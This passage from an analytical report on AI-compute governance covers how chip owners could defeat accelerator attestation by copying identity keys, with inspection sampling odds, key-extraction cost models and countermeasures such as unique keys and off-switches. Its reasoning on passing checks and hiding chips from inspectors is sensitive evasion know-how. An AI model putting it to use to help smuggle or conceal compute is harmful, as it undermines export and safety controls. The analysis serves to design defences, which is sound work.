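| Operating hours | A difference between past reports and the chip itself | The owner puts the chip's true hours into the false reports |
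| Register | Scrapped, unregistered or wrongly paired devices | The copy repeats the registered details |
| Simultaneous work | One server posing as many accelerators | The owner supplies enough other GPUs |

A careful owner can pass most of these checks by keeping accelerator A silent in Kaliningrad and letting one copy answer in Gdansk. The owner could also bring A back for an announced inspection after having it sign messages until its counter caught up. The simultaneous calculation is a bigger obstacle, because the owner would have to replace each smuggled GPU with a comparable one, which removes much of the profit. Being sure that the chip is in Gdansk requires a physical inspection.

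### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can look for missing chips by checking a random sample instead of the whole fleet. If 1% of the accelerators in a large fleet are missing and inspectors choose 300 at random from the register, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Share missing | 100 inspected | 300 inspected | 1,000 inspected |
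|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Inspecting 300 chips works about as well for a fleet of a million accelerators as for one of 100,000, if the same share is missing. Detecting a smaller missing share takes proportionally more inspections, so a 95% chance of detecting that 0.1% are missing requires about 3,000.

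The calculation assumes that the owner can't predict the sample or move chips between sites to fill gaps. It also leaves out travel. If 100,000 accelerators are spread evenly over 100 sites, inspectors checking 300 at random would have to visit about 95 sites. Visiting three sites and checking every chip there would be much cheaper, but if all the missing chips came from one site, the inspectors would have only a 3% chance of choosing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that inspections are usable today but labour-intensive and hard to scale. CSET recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious pings, but a well-copied key produces no suspicious pings, so some visits have to be random.

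The inspector needs to do more than count boxes, because the owner could put a dummy in accelerator A's slot, perhaps with the copied key inside. The inspector should disconnect the server from every network, so that it can't forward a challenge, and then have the accelerator sign a nonce and do a demanding computation.

A fingerprint test would be much more useful during an on-site inspection than in a remote check. The inspector is next to the chip, so it doesn't matter that the test takes 2.9 seconds or that its duration varies. If the fingerprint is stable and hard to imitate, the test could expose a different GPU that has accelerator A's key.

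### What it costs to hide a thousand chips

Extracting keys has a fixed cost, *F*, for developing the method and buying equipment, and a cost for each chip. Let *c* be the work on one chip, *q* the share of chips that the work ruins, *V* the value of a chip and *m* the number of usable chips at the end. Then

cost per usable chip = *F*/*m* + (*c* + *qV*)/(1 − *q*).

Published cost estimates are rough. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for building AI models directly into chips, puts the equipment for invasive analysis at $500,000 to $2 million, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. TamperSec's founder, again posting as jonathan h, estimated that the laboratory work to modify one chip would probably cost less than $1,000. TamperSec sells protection against such attacks, and the estimate excludes the cost of developing the method and of any ruined chips. Nobody has published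 a successful attack on a data-centre GPU's identity key.

Suppose the attack costs $5 million to develop and ruins one chip in ten, and each chip is worth $30,000. The table compares a model in which every chip shares one key with a model in which each chip has its own.

| Chips to hide | Shared key, $1,000 of work | Unique keys, $1,000 of work each | Unique keys, $20,000 of work each |
|---|---|---|---|
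| 100 | $50,044 | $54,444 | $75,556 |
| 1,000 | $5,004 | $9,444 | $30,556 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $4,944 | $26,056 |

Giving each device its own key matters more than any single barrier around it, because with a shared key the attacker has to succeed only once. If a better enclosure raised the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $20,000, an owner who wanted to hide 10,000 chips would pay about $2 more per chip if they shared a key, and over $21,000 more per chip if each had its own.

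Unique keys help only if the verifier counts each key as one device. In the TEE.fail attack, one stolen Intel key was enough to forge reports on any computer, because many verifiers accept any genuine processor. With such a verifier, unique keys are in effect shared keys. A flaw that lets software read every chip's key would also reduce the work of stealing each one to almost nothing.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) aims for security across a fleet of chips, against a state with physical access to 10,000 or more of them. It proposes small circuits inside each chip that stop it working unless they regularly receive a signed licence. The circuits check signatures with a public key, so the chip holds no secret licensing key to steal, but an attacker could still try to disable the circuits.

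Changing the design can raise the fixed cost again. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying important parts of the chips, so that an attack developed for one design works on only a fraction of the fleet. If accelerators came in five designs and each needed its own $5 million attack, the owner would have to spend $25 million to be able to hide any chip in the fleet.

A smuggler will compare these costs with the extra profit from a restricted market. If a $30,000 chip sells there for $45,000, spending $9,444 on its key still leaves a profit, but spending $30,556 doesn't. A state that wants the computing power may pay more than any market price.

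Hiding more chips lowers the cost of extracting each key but raises the chance that inspections will discover the operation. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with 300 random inspections, an owner who hides 100 chips has a 26% chance of discovery but pays $54,444 per key even at the lower labour cost, which is more than each chip is worth. Hiding 1,000 chips reduces the cost to $9,444 per key but raises the chance of discovery to 95%. An owner who could buy the method from someone who had already developed it would avoid the high cost per key in a small operation, but would still risk discovery.
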